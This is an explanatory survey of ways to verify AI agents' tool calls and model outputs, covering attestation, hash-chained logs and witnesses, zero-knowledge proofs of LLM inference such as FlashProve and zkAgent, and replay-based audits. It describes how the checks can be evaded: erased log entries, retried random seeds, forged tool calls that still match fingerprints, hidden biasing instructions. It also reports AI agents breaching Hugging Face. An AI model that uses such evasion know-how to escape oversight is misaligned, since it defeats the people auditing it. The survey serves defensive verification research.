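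Attestation can let a user rely on a provider's receipts without trusting the provider. The runtime creates its signing key inside the protected area, and the attestation includes the matching public key. As long as the hardware protection holds, the provider never has the signing key, so a valid receipt must come from the runtime whose code the verifier checked.

VeriTrade uses a proxy on such hardware for public market data. The proxy forwards each request to the price service and attests to the request and the response. In the general tests, it added at most 18% to the response time, much less than a web proof did. But the proxy reads everything in plain text, and requests to the model contain secret access keys, so Grigor and colleagues use web proofs for those requests.

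The user now has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the chip. Grigor and colleagues cite attacks that extracted keys from protected hardware, and anyone with the attestation key can sign a false attestation. The signed measurement from launch also still looks correct if an attacker takes over the program later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes checks at launch as well established but continuous checks during operation as "largely undefined".

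Several companies are trying to standardise this kind of evidence. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took over governance of TRACE, a specification that the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. A TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software that ran, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the specification builds on existing internet standards, including RFC 9334, and developers downloaded its software library nearly 135,000 times in the first ten weeks. Downloads don't show how many organisations use it. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the library's download page, describes it as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways.

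### Calls that never enter the log

Receipts show that calls took place, but users may also want to know that there were no others. Suppose the model called both return tools and reported only the higher figure. The receipt for 15% would be genuine, but the user would need a complete log to learn about the 9.54%.

Developers often protect a log with a hash chain. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also covers the previous hash:

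hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

If someone edits an old entry in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps this kind of log for AI agents. Anyone can check the chain without a key.

But whoever holds the log can remove an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow. If the log contains the mean call, the compound call and the final answer, the provider can delete the compound call and create a new chain of two entries that passes every check.

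An outside witness can prevent this by regularly storing the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness has stored "three entries" and h₃, a log with two entries fails the check. The witness has to be independent of the provider, because a witness run by the provider gives customers no additional evidence.

A witness protects only the entries that existed when it last stored the hash. It can't detect a call the provider never recorded. Gopalakrishna raises a similar problem, in which a compromised party verifies a proof, acts on it and never logs it. For actions under a policy, Gopalakrishna proposes blocking every request without a valid proof. A bank could likewise refuse any payment order unless a witness confirms that it is in the log. The bank's own records would also reveal a payment missing from the agent's log. A calculation on the provider's own machine leaves no such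 outside record, so a hidden call to the compound tool is harder to detect than a hidden payment.

Logs can also be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kuan told Help Net Security that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions and that, according to the company's account, investigators could retrieve only some of the logs.

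### Valid signatures on false values

A signature identifies who supplied a value, but the value can still be false. Maxwell notes that a faulty or malicious server can report success for an action it never carried out, and the proxy will then sign a valid receipt for the false report. In Basu's tests, 1.3% of claims with the top rating were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned an error that the model repeated accurately.

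Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness. In Gopalakrishna's main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. Generating a proof of this kind takes 6.2 milliseconds, and verifying it takes 1 millisecond. But the proof only covers the amount the agent committed to, and a dishonest agent could commit to a smaller amount than the one in the order system.

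Gopalakrishna's preferred solution is to create the proof next to the order system and have that system sign the commitment. Another solution is to combine the proof with an attestation that a particular program read the amount, though Gopalakrishna has so far tested this only with a simulated attestation service. Both solutions stop the agent from substituting a different amount, but neither can correct a wrong amount in the order system.

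In the investment example, suppose the fund's server signs a final value of 120 when the holdings were worth 110. The true compound rate is then √(110/100) − 1, or about 4.88%. The signature on 120 is still valid, as are the receipt and the proof that the compound tool returned 9.54%.

A second source can expose such an error. For important claims, Basu recommends querying an independent service, which might report a closing price of $148.50 where the agent reported $150. This helps only if the second source didn't copy the first. Epistemic Guard is designed to detect copies of the same report on different websites. In Maxwell's tests, it detected every copy in which about 15% of the words had changed, 40% of those with about 30% changed, and none of the more heavily rewritten ones.

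## Can the model run that chose the tool be proved?

A model's tool choice is the output of a computation, just as 15% is the output of the mean tool, so a prover can prove it in the same general way. The program is the language model, its input is the question with the list of tools, and its output is the tool call. Such a proof would show the user in the investment example that the model she pays for produced the call to the mean tool, and that the provider didn't use a cheaper model or change the call afterwards.

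Proving a language model's run is difficult because the model does far more arithmetic than most of the tools it calls. For years, only small models were practical to prove. During 2026, larger ones became practical too, at least for short texts.

### From weights to the name of a tool

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by matrices of weights and applies a few other functions in between. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score, and a decoding rule uses these scores to pick one token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

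Suppose the model has started writing a tool call, and the next token will be either "mean" or "compound". The final step receives the numbers (2, 1). Its weights are (3, 1) for "mean" and (2, 2) for "compound". "Mean" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and "compound" scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token chooses the mean tool.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes what a proof of such a run shows. The architecture A, meaning the arrangement and size of the layers, is public. The provider keeps the weights W secret but publishes a commitment to them, Com(W). For an input x and an output y, the verifier accepts if the proof shows that some weights W match Com(W) and make A turn x into y. Every proof refers to the same commitment, so the provider can't switch to other weights for a particular request.

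Most of the arithmetic in a run is matrix multiplication. A verifier that has only the commitment can't multiply the weights by a random vector, as Freivalds' check requires, but the prover can do this multiplication and prove the result. In the example, the verifier picks a random number t, say 3, and combines the two claimed scores into (1 − t) × 7 + t × 6 = 4. The same combination of the two lists of weights is −2 × (3, 1) + 3 × (2, 2) = (0, 4), and multiplying (2, 1) by this list also gives 4. If the prover had swapped the scores to make "compound" win, the first calculation would have given 9 instead of 4. For large matrices, sum-check can reduce the comparison to a single value of a polynomial that encodes the weights, and the prover shows that this value matches the commitment.

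The other functions don't translate easily into additions and multiplications. One of them, softmax, turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For the scores 7 and 6, it gives "mean" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A finite field has no exponentials, so *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lists them in a table of 65,536 inputs and their outputs, and the prover shows that each pair of values it used is in the table. The proof replaces division with multiplication, as the equations for the mean tool did. Using the tables changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 in all the tests.

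NanoZK proves each layer separately. Each proof refers to a hash of the layer's input and a hash of its output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output hash matches the next layer's input hash. For a model with 32 layers, the total soundness error is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) instead uses recursive proofs, in which later proofs verify earlier ones, and needs no trusted setup.

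Finally, the prover must show that it followed the decoding rule. If the rule always takes the highest-scoring token, the prover must show that no other token scored higher. Many services instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "compound" would come up 27% of the time in the example. A provider that controlled the draw could repeat it until its preferred tool came up, then prove that result. Gong and colleagues describe deployments that prevent this with a public, committed seed, a number from which a program calculates all the random draws. The provider must commit to the seed before it knows the question. Otherwise, it could try several seeds and keep one that selects the tool it prefers.

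### One pass over a whole transcript

An agent's run contains many tokens and often several tool calls. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the whole run together. It uses language models' causal mask, which limits the calculation for each token to that token and the ones before it.

A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A prover that has the finished transcript can run the model once on the whole text to get the scores at every position. It then proves that each token the model wrote is the one the decoding rule picks from the scores at the previous position. For 512 tokens, the single pass covers 512 positions, while a separate proof for each token, covering all the text so far, would bring the total to 131,328.

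A single pass must give the same scores as the original run. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they scale and round the model's decimals. If the scale depended on the text, a later token could change how an earlier token's values are rounded, and the scores might no longer match. zkAgent derives its scale from the weights alone. According to the paper, the scheme is also "unconditionally complete", meaning no input can stop an honest prover from producing a proof.

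The model didn't write the tool results in the transcript, so its scores can't be used to check whether they are genuine. zkAgent requires a separate sub-proof for each result. This is a zkVM proof of execution if the tool is a program, or a zkTLS proof of the session if the result came from a web service. The final proof connects these sub-proofs with the model's run. It also covers the conversion of text tokens into numbers at the start and the decoding at the end, which earlier systems left out. Without proof of the decoding step, a provider could prove the scores correctly and still report a token that the decoding rule would not have produced.

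On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. For a real coding-assistant run, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds. Basu's objection that such proofs take minutes is still roughly right for that run. But a delay of a minute or two would matter little for an investment report that a client reads the next day.

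GPT-2 is very small by current standards. Its smallest version has 124 million weights, while the model in Anthropic's tests below has 400 billion.

### How the costs have fallen

Gong and colleagues report that two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, respectively produced a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes and proved a run of GPT-2 in about 25 seconds. *zkAgent* claims its system is 767 times as fast as zkGPT, which would imply that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token, far more than 25. The difference may come from the length of the text, since a proof for one new token also has to cover everything before it.

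*NanoZK* aimed for small proofs on ordinary processors. Each half of a layer has a proof of about 3.5 kilobytes, and the proofs for a 12-layer model add up to about 83 kilobytes. Proving time grows quickly with a model's width, the number of values that represent each token. At a width of 128, a complete layer took 94.2 seconds to prove, and at 256 the computer ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. *NanoZK* projects that a graphics processor (GPU) could prove one layer of that model in about 68 seconds and all 12 in about 14 minutes, but did not measure these times.

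To save time, an auditor could check only some of NanoZK's layers. Wang ranks the layers by how much an error in each would affect the output. Choosing the top half covered on average 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than choosing half at random. But a provider that can predict the ranking can falsify the unchecked layers, and Wang states that full soundness requires checking every layer.

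| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one proof | One Nvidia A100 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 25 seconds for one proof | 32-thread processor |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, smallest version | About 14 minutes for one run (projected) | GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 seconds per token | Not comparable with the rest |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | One Nvidia H100 |

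These systems differ in hardware, text length and what they prove, so the table allows only a rough comparison. FlashProve took about a hundredth of the time zkLLM did, even though the model it was run on, Llama 4 Maverick, uses somewhat more weights for each token (about 17 billion, compared with 13 billion). But FlashProve's proofs are much larger, at about 19 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 200 kilobytes.

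### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes an earlier public commitment by Anthropic to develop such a prototype.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons a response might not come from the advertised model. A service that passes requests to several models might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might tamper with the tokens on their way to the user. FlashProve lets a provider commit to a model and then prove, with a zero-knowledge SNARK, that each response came from it.

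*Sable* (2026) compares its own system with FlashProve and explains that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, with tables for the non-linear steps. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are still 6 to 27 times smaller than Sable's, but FlashProve handles shorter texts.

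The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network is active for each token. They used a version with weights compressed to four bits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these measurements:

- The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and this covers roughly 16 million requests.
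- The user downloads a commitment of 6.5 megabytes once.
- One H100 with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. It also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes.
- Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

At this speed, one H100 would take more than four years to use up the 16 million requests, so the 39 minutes hardly matter. The time each proof takes matters much more. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Proving every tool choice would therefore be expensive for a large service, but a provider could limit proofs to payments and other important calls.

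Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) says that, according to Anthropic's technical report, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not released its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its figures as alpha results and, like FlashProve, uses whole-number arithmetic, though Attestable's limit of about 16,000 tokens is much higher than FlashProve's.

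#### Formal verification

The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Their fast C++ verifier has no such proof, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test.

Anthropic acknowledges that, even with these proofs, its three separate descriptions of FlashProve (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code) may not match. A person also still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended claims.

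No part of the prover has been formally verified. A bug in it could stop an honest provider from producing a valid proof or reveal something about the weights, but a correct verifier would still reject false claims.

#### Limits

Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype. Infobae lists the restrictions from the technical report:

- The whole text can be at most 1,024 tokens long.
- The model must be a mixture of experts.
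- The proof covers whole-number arithmetic and deterministic decoding, so a response from ordinary decimal arithmetic or random draws may differ from what it covers.
- The proof hides the weights but not the architecture.
- The time that a proof takes could reveal something about the weights.

The first restriction severely limits tool use, because the names, descriptions and schemas of many tools could fill most of the 1,024 tokens before the user asks anything.

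The restriction to whole numbers is a problem even for short texts. Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds decimals slightly differently. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point runs. None of them matched the whole-number model's highest-scoring token at every position, even though nobody had swapped the model. Small rounding differences can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, and if those scores belong to "mean" and "compound", the two versions of the model call different tools.

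An honest provider that serves the floating-point version would therefore often be unable to prove its responses. It could serve the whole-number version instead. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that accepts tokens other than the highest-scoring one, but this weakens the guarantee. If the rule accepts both "mean" and "compound" at some position, the proof can't rule out that the provider swapped the model's choice for the other token.

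The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but every token in a tool call needs to be checked. The researchers also tested checking every token and found no measurable difference in speed, because the single pass has to process every position of the text anyway. FlashProve's code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its repository, and Anthropic has not announced any use of it in Claude.

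### Proving the ordinary version by random sampling

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, criticises FlashProve for proving a stand-in instead of the model that providers run. Song also notes that if a provider fails to produce a proof whenever the stand-in and the real model disagree, an observer can learn about hidden values inside the model from each failure.

FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's normal software and arithmetic unchanged. It works in four steps:

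1. The provider commits to the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions, and the rule and key for random draws.
2. While the model answers, the system records the values that pass between blocks of its computation.
3. After the response, the prover commits to this record, and the Fiat–Shamir method picks a random sample of blocks and generated tokens. Blocks that take more computing are more likely to be in the sample.
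4. For each sampled block, the prover shows that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, within a permitted rounding error.

Each check starts from the values the model's own run produced, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. On five models, the system made no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and related steps, or in 1.96 million rows of other operations.

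Sampling produces both the saving and the main weakness. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or at least half of the generated tokens break the rules. This threshold determines the number of samples through the spot-checking formula, and a lower threshold requires more samples. Song assumes that a provider may try 2⁶⁴ times and wants it to succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt may succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. If half the items are bad, 105 samples miss all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The system draws 105 samples from each of three groups, for a total of 315.

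| Share of bad work that the guarantee covers | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose the default to guard against providers that cheat to save money. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, practically every block of that run will be wrong, so checking a sample of blocks will almost certainly reveal the fraud. A provider that mixes two models and stays below the threshold can save at most half the cost.

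Changing a tool choice is a different kind of fraud because it can take a single token. If a response has 200 tokens and the provider replaces "compound" with "mean", only 0.5% of the tokens are wrong. If each token is equally likely to be sampled, 105 draws miss the changed one about 59% of the time. If the sample includes it, the provider can discard the proof and make a new one with a different sample. This change is far too small for the guarantee to cover, even at the strictest threshold in the table, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output.

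Song also excludes a provider that retries the random draws with different values for its own contribution. If the compound tool has a 27% probability, the provider would need about four attempts on average to get it at that position. Every attempt would follow the committed rule, so even a complete proof of the final response would be valid despite the retries.

FlashProve-Next also does not prove that tool outputs are true. It records a tool's output as part of the model's input and proves how the model continued from there. A user who wants evidence of where a tool result came from needs something like zkAgent's sub-proofs.

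The system is also far from ready for large models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion weights, took 450.2 seconds on a GPU. Checking the 8-megabyte proof took 10.1 milliseconds. The test used a weaker soundness target, an error of 2⁻²⁰, and Song has not yet completed the zero-knowledge argument for the version of the prover that ran it.

### Who chose, and whether the choice was right

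A complete proof of the run that allows no changed tokens shows that the declared model made this choice on this input. In the investment example, the provider could not substitute a cheaper model to choose the tool, or change the arguments after the declared model wrote them. If the provider shortened the user's question, the change would appear in the input.

A model that confuses two tools with similar descriptions still follows its weights exactly, so the proof would not rule out this mistake. In the example above, the proof shows only that the weights give "mean" a score of 7 and "compound" a score of 6. Nor would the proof rule out that the model learned in training to prefer figures that sell the fund. zkAgent could prove the choice, the tool result and the reported 15% together even though the answer is wrong.

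The input can also cause the wrong choice. Suppose the provider adds a hidden instruction to report whichever average is higher. FlashProve-Next would prove that the model ran with the committed instructions, but it deliberately keeps their text secret. A provider could also describe the mean tool to the model as "finds how fast an investment grew". That description would justify choosing the tool, and the proof would be valid.

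Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof about secret weights doesn't show that those weights belong to a capable model.

The proof makes other evidence about the choice more useful. Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one the public receives. Suppose an evaluator finds that a committed model confuses the two return tools in 5% of questions like the user's. With a proof, the user knows that this model, rather than another, chose her tool, so the 5% figure applies to questions like hers as long as the model behaves the same way outside the test. She still doesn't know whether it confused the tools on her question.

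## Can rerunning the model replace a proof?

A verifier that has its own copy of the model can check an answer by replay: running the model again on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. In the investment example, the verifier would give its copy the same question and list of tools, and check whether it again calls the mean tool on 100, 150, 120. The provider doesn't have to produce a proof and can usually keep its normal software.

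The record must contain everything the model read. If the run included earlier tool calls, the verifier supplies the recorded results instead of calling the tools again, because a second call might return a newer share price or send a payment twice. The record must also include the tool descriptions, since they influence which tool the model calls. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that contain a hash of an agent's tools, so a verifier would notice if someone had changed them since certification. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description.

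Replay would be easy if a model always gave the same output for the same input, but it often doesn't.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds 4 again, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that it adds in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, and Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list several things that can change the order:

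- how many other requests the server is processing at that moment;
- the type of processor, and how many processors share the work;
- the version of the software and the routines it uses;
- whether the model reads a whole text at once or writes it token by token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can even affect which parts of the network process a token.

As with FlashProve's whole-number model, these tiny differences can change which token the model picks. One different token changes the input for all the later ones, so the outputs diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran the same input through the model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times. The model always took the highest-scoring token, with no random draws, and still produced 80 different outputs. A verifier that required an exact match would reject many honest answers.

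He's team also showed that special routines can remove most of this variation if the model, software and hardware stay the same. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, build on such a uniform setting. Their validators regenerate only parts of a text and require an exact match. A 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds to write, and regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds. If a text has k segments, f of them false, and q validators each check r random segments, then

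Pr[at least one validator finds a false segment] = 1 − (C(k − f, r) / C(k, r))^q,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. With 20 segments, two of them false, one validator that checks three segments finds a false one 28% of the time. Ten such validators find one 96% of the time.

Most providers use varied hardware and their own software, so a verifier can't rely on exact matches. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how reproducible their outputs were.

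### Measuring the distance from a reference run

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates small differences. Like zkAgent, the verifier gets the scores at every position from one pass over the finished text, rather than generating its own. Each position's scores are based on the provider's preceding text, so one early difference can't make the rest diverge. This pass often has three to five times the throughput of generating the text.

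The verifier must also reproduce the random draws used to choose tokens. Popular software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. A verifier with the same seed gets the same numbers.

In the earlier example, "mean" scored 7 and "compound" scored 6. Suppose the seed adds 0.2 to "mean" and 1.5 to "compound". The totals are 7.2 and 7.5, so the model picks "compound". If the provider reports "mean", its token falls 0.3 short. In general, let ℓᵢ be the score of token i, gᵢ its random number, T the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance matters) and c the token the provider reported. The shortfall is

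δ = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

δ is 0 when the verifier picks the same token. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on different machines.

The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They changed one setting at a time, for example by storing each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), which saves memory and money. They report the results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.9993, so the detector ranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs wrongly.

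However, an auditor who checks many honest answers needs a low false-alarm rate, so the next table counts only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms. The scores are scaled so that guessing still gives about 0.5. The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
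| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Detection takes many tokens because an altered model often matches the original on more than 95% of them. The verifier missed the small change in temperature here, but detected it from a few thousand tokens when using the same hardware and software as the provider.

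The user has to decide how much variation counts as honest. Hugging Face's widely used program ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly but differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit version did. The researchers left Hugging Face's program out of their main honest group. If they had included it, the detector would have had to tolerate differences as large as the 8-bit version's.

They also tried the method on five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. They needed no seed because they set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draws. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit format it advertises. The other three differed more, but two used an older template for the model's instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A service could cheat on this test by running the full model only when the temperature is zero.

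### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

The tokens alone reveal little about a run, so TOPLOC also uses values computed inside the model. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects them least. It encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of values. The verifier runs the model over the same text, recomputes the largest values, and checks that they roughly match the polynomial.

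Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or number format in their tests, with no false alarms, and that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. But they list 8-bit inference among the method's limitations, and Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold failed to detect quantization. Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values with a random projection that both parties know. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from only two tokens.

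Karvonen and colleagues raise a more serious objection to all such fingerprints. A matching fingerprint shows that a text and a set of internal values are consistent with the model, but not that the model produced the text. Suppose the model would have called the compound tool. The provider can instead write a call to the mean tool by hand, run the genuine model over it, and submit the fingerprint of that run, which will match.

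Fingerprints still work against a provider that wants to save money, because the provider has to run the full model to compute them. To detect a forged tool call, the verifier must also check the choice of tokens, as Token-DiFR does.

### Audits when the weights are secret

All these methods require the verifier to have the weights, which rules out outside checks on closed models. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine replay with proofs so that only the provider needs them:

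1. The provider commits to the full-precision model. For each answer, it also commits to the scores that led to each token.
2. An auditor sends questions that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, it reveals who it is and demands a proof.
3. The provider reruns the full-precision model over the same tokens and proves how far the original scores were from the new ones.

The distance in the main tests is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the original run gave "mean" 73% and "compound" 27%, and the rerun gives 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.13. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the run used 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when a model with 8 billion weights replaced it.

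A single audit caught a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, but caught 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. The auditor can compensate by running many audits. If the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and an audit of one of those requests has a 1% chance of detecting it, about 3,000 audits will find at least one case with 95% probability. To avoid false accusations, Guo and colleagues require at least four suspicious answers among 3,000 daily audits. This lowers the chance of detection to about 35% on any one day, but the provider is still extremely unlikely to evade detection for a whole month.

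The researchers tested only thousands of requests, so they used a statistical model of rare events to estimate the false-alarm rate at below 1 in 100,000. Their prototype runs the "proof" step in a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust that processor, although the researchers present the method as needing no trusted hardware. This step took 400 to 900 times as long as a normal run. The overall overhead stays small only because audits are rare, and keeping the records slowed the service by at most 1%.

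The method assumes that a cheating provider is trying to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. A provider that alters one customer's tool call is outside those assumptions.

### Tests that a customer can run alone

IMMACULATE and TOPLOC both need the provider's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found only one that lets a customer check, without the provider's help, whether the service matches what was promised. This test, called model equality testing, compares the distribution of the service's answers with that of the reference model's answers. Its median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% with about ten answers per question. In 2024 the test's inventors found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models differed from the published weights.

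The comparison requires answers from a trusted copy of the model. Zhou and colleagues say that customers of a closed model can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which reveals changes but not whether the model was ever the right one.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) suggests using the vendor's own service as the reference. The customer makes trivial requests, such as for a random number between 1 and 100, many times in several languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own most common answers. In tests on 165 models, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 one-word questions, the rate was 10.6%.

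These rates come from comparing two halves of the answers collected from the same model. Copies of one model run by different companies can differ more. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the answers differed by more than the test tolerates. The test can't distinguish a company that swapped the model from one that only runs it differently. It also measures a service's average behavior, so it can't detect a single altered tool call.

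### Two providers and a referee

Refereed delegation gives an exact answer without a cryptographic proof, but needs a second provider. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described it in 2011. Both providers run the same program and commit to its complete state after every step. The verifier accepts the result if the providers agree, and otherwise searches for the step that caused the dispute.

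Suppose the run has a million steps. The verifier asks both providers for the hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, it searches the second half next; otherwise, it searches the first. Each round halves the range, so after 20 rounds a single step remains (2²⁰ is just over a million). The providers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The verifier runs the step itself and learns who is wrong. The providers need to reveal only the values that the step uses and the hashes that link those values to their commitments.

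The guarantee requires at least one honest provider. An honest provider's states are all correct, so the state that both accept is correct, and the verifier's own calculation matches the honest provider's result. If both providers collude, they can agree on any false answer, and the search never starts. AI debate applies this structure to questions that a human has to judge.

Verde, a system that Arasu Arun and colleagues published in 2025, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. It narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the verifier then repeats. Rounding is a problem here too, because two honest providers with different processors may get results that differ in the last digit. Verde's companion software, RepOps, fixes the order of the additions so that different processors return exactly the same numbers.

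### Replay compared with proofs

In 2025 Ong and colleagues dismissed cryptographic proofs as impractical, partly because they estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days for the commitment. They assumed a separate proof for every token. At FlashProve's speed, the proof would take about 18 seconds, although FlashProve can't yet handle texts that long. Replay still takes much less computation, so the choice depends mainly on who may have the weights and what the verifier needs to know.

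| Check | Extra work | Who needs the weights | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | One pass by the verifier | Provider and verifier | The tokens are close to what the declared model picks with this seed |
| TOPLOC | One pass by the verifier, small records by the provider | Provider and verifier | The declared model read this text |
| IMMACULATE | At most 1%, plus a proof for each audited request | Provider | The provider doesn't cheat on a large share of requests |
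| Bruckner's test | About 120 or more short questions | Provider | The service answers like the reference on average |
| Refereed delegation | A complete second run | Both providers | The result is exact if one provider is honest |
| FlashProve | About 72 times the normal processing time | Provider | The committed whole-number model produced this response |

Unlike FlashProve's guarantee, the AUC figures for replay cover only the changes that the researchers tried, so they are not a soundness error. Passing many replays does limit how often a provider can deviate. Zhou uses the spot-checking formula to bound the share ε of answers that would fail. After n passed checks, ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence level 1 − α. At 95% confidence (α = 5%), a provider that passes 100 checks deviates in at most about 3% of cases, and one that passes 1,000 in at most 0.3%.

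### What a rerun reveals about a tool choice

Replay shows whether this model would have made this choice, and it can also show how close the choice was. The verifier gets the scores of all the tokens, so it can see that "mean" had a probability of 73% and "compound" 27%. A zero-knowledge proof would keep those numbers secret.

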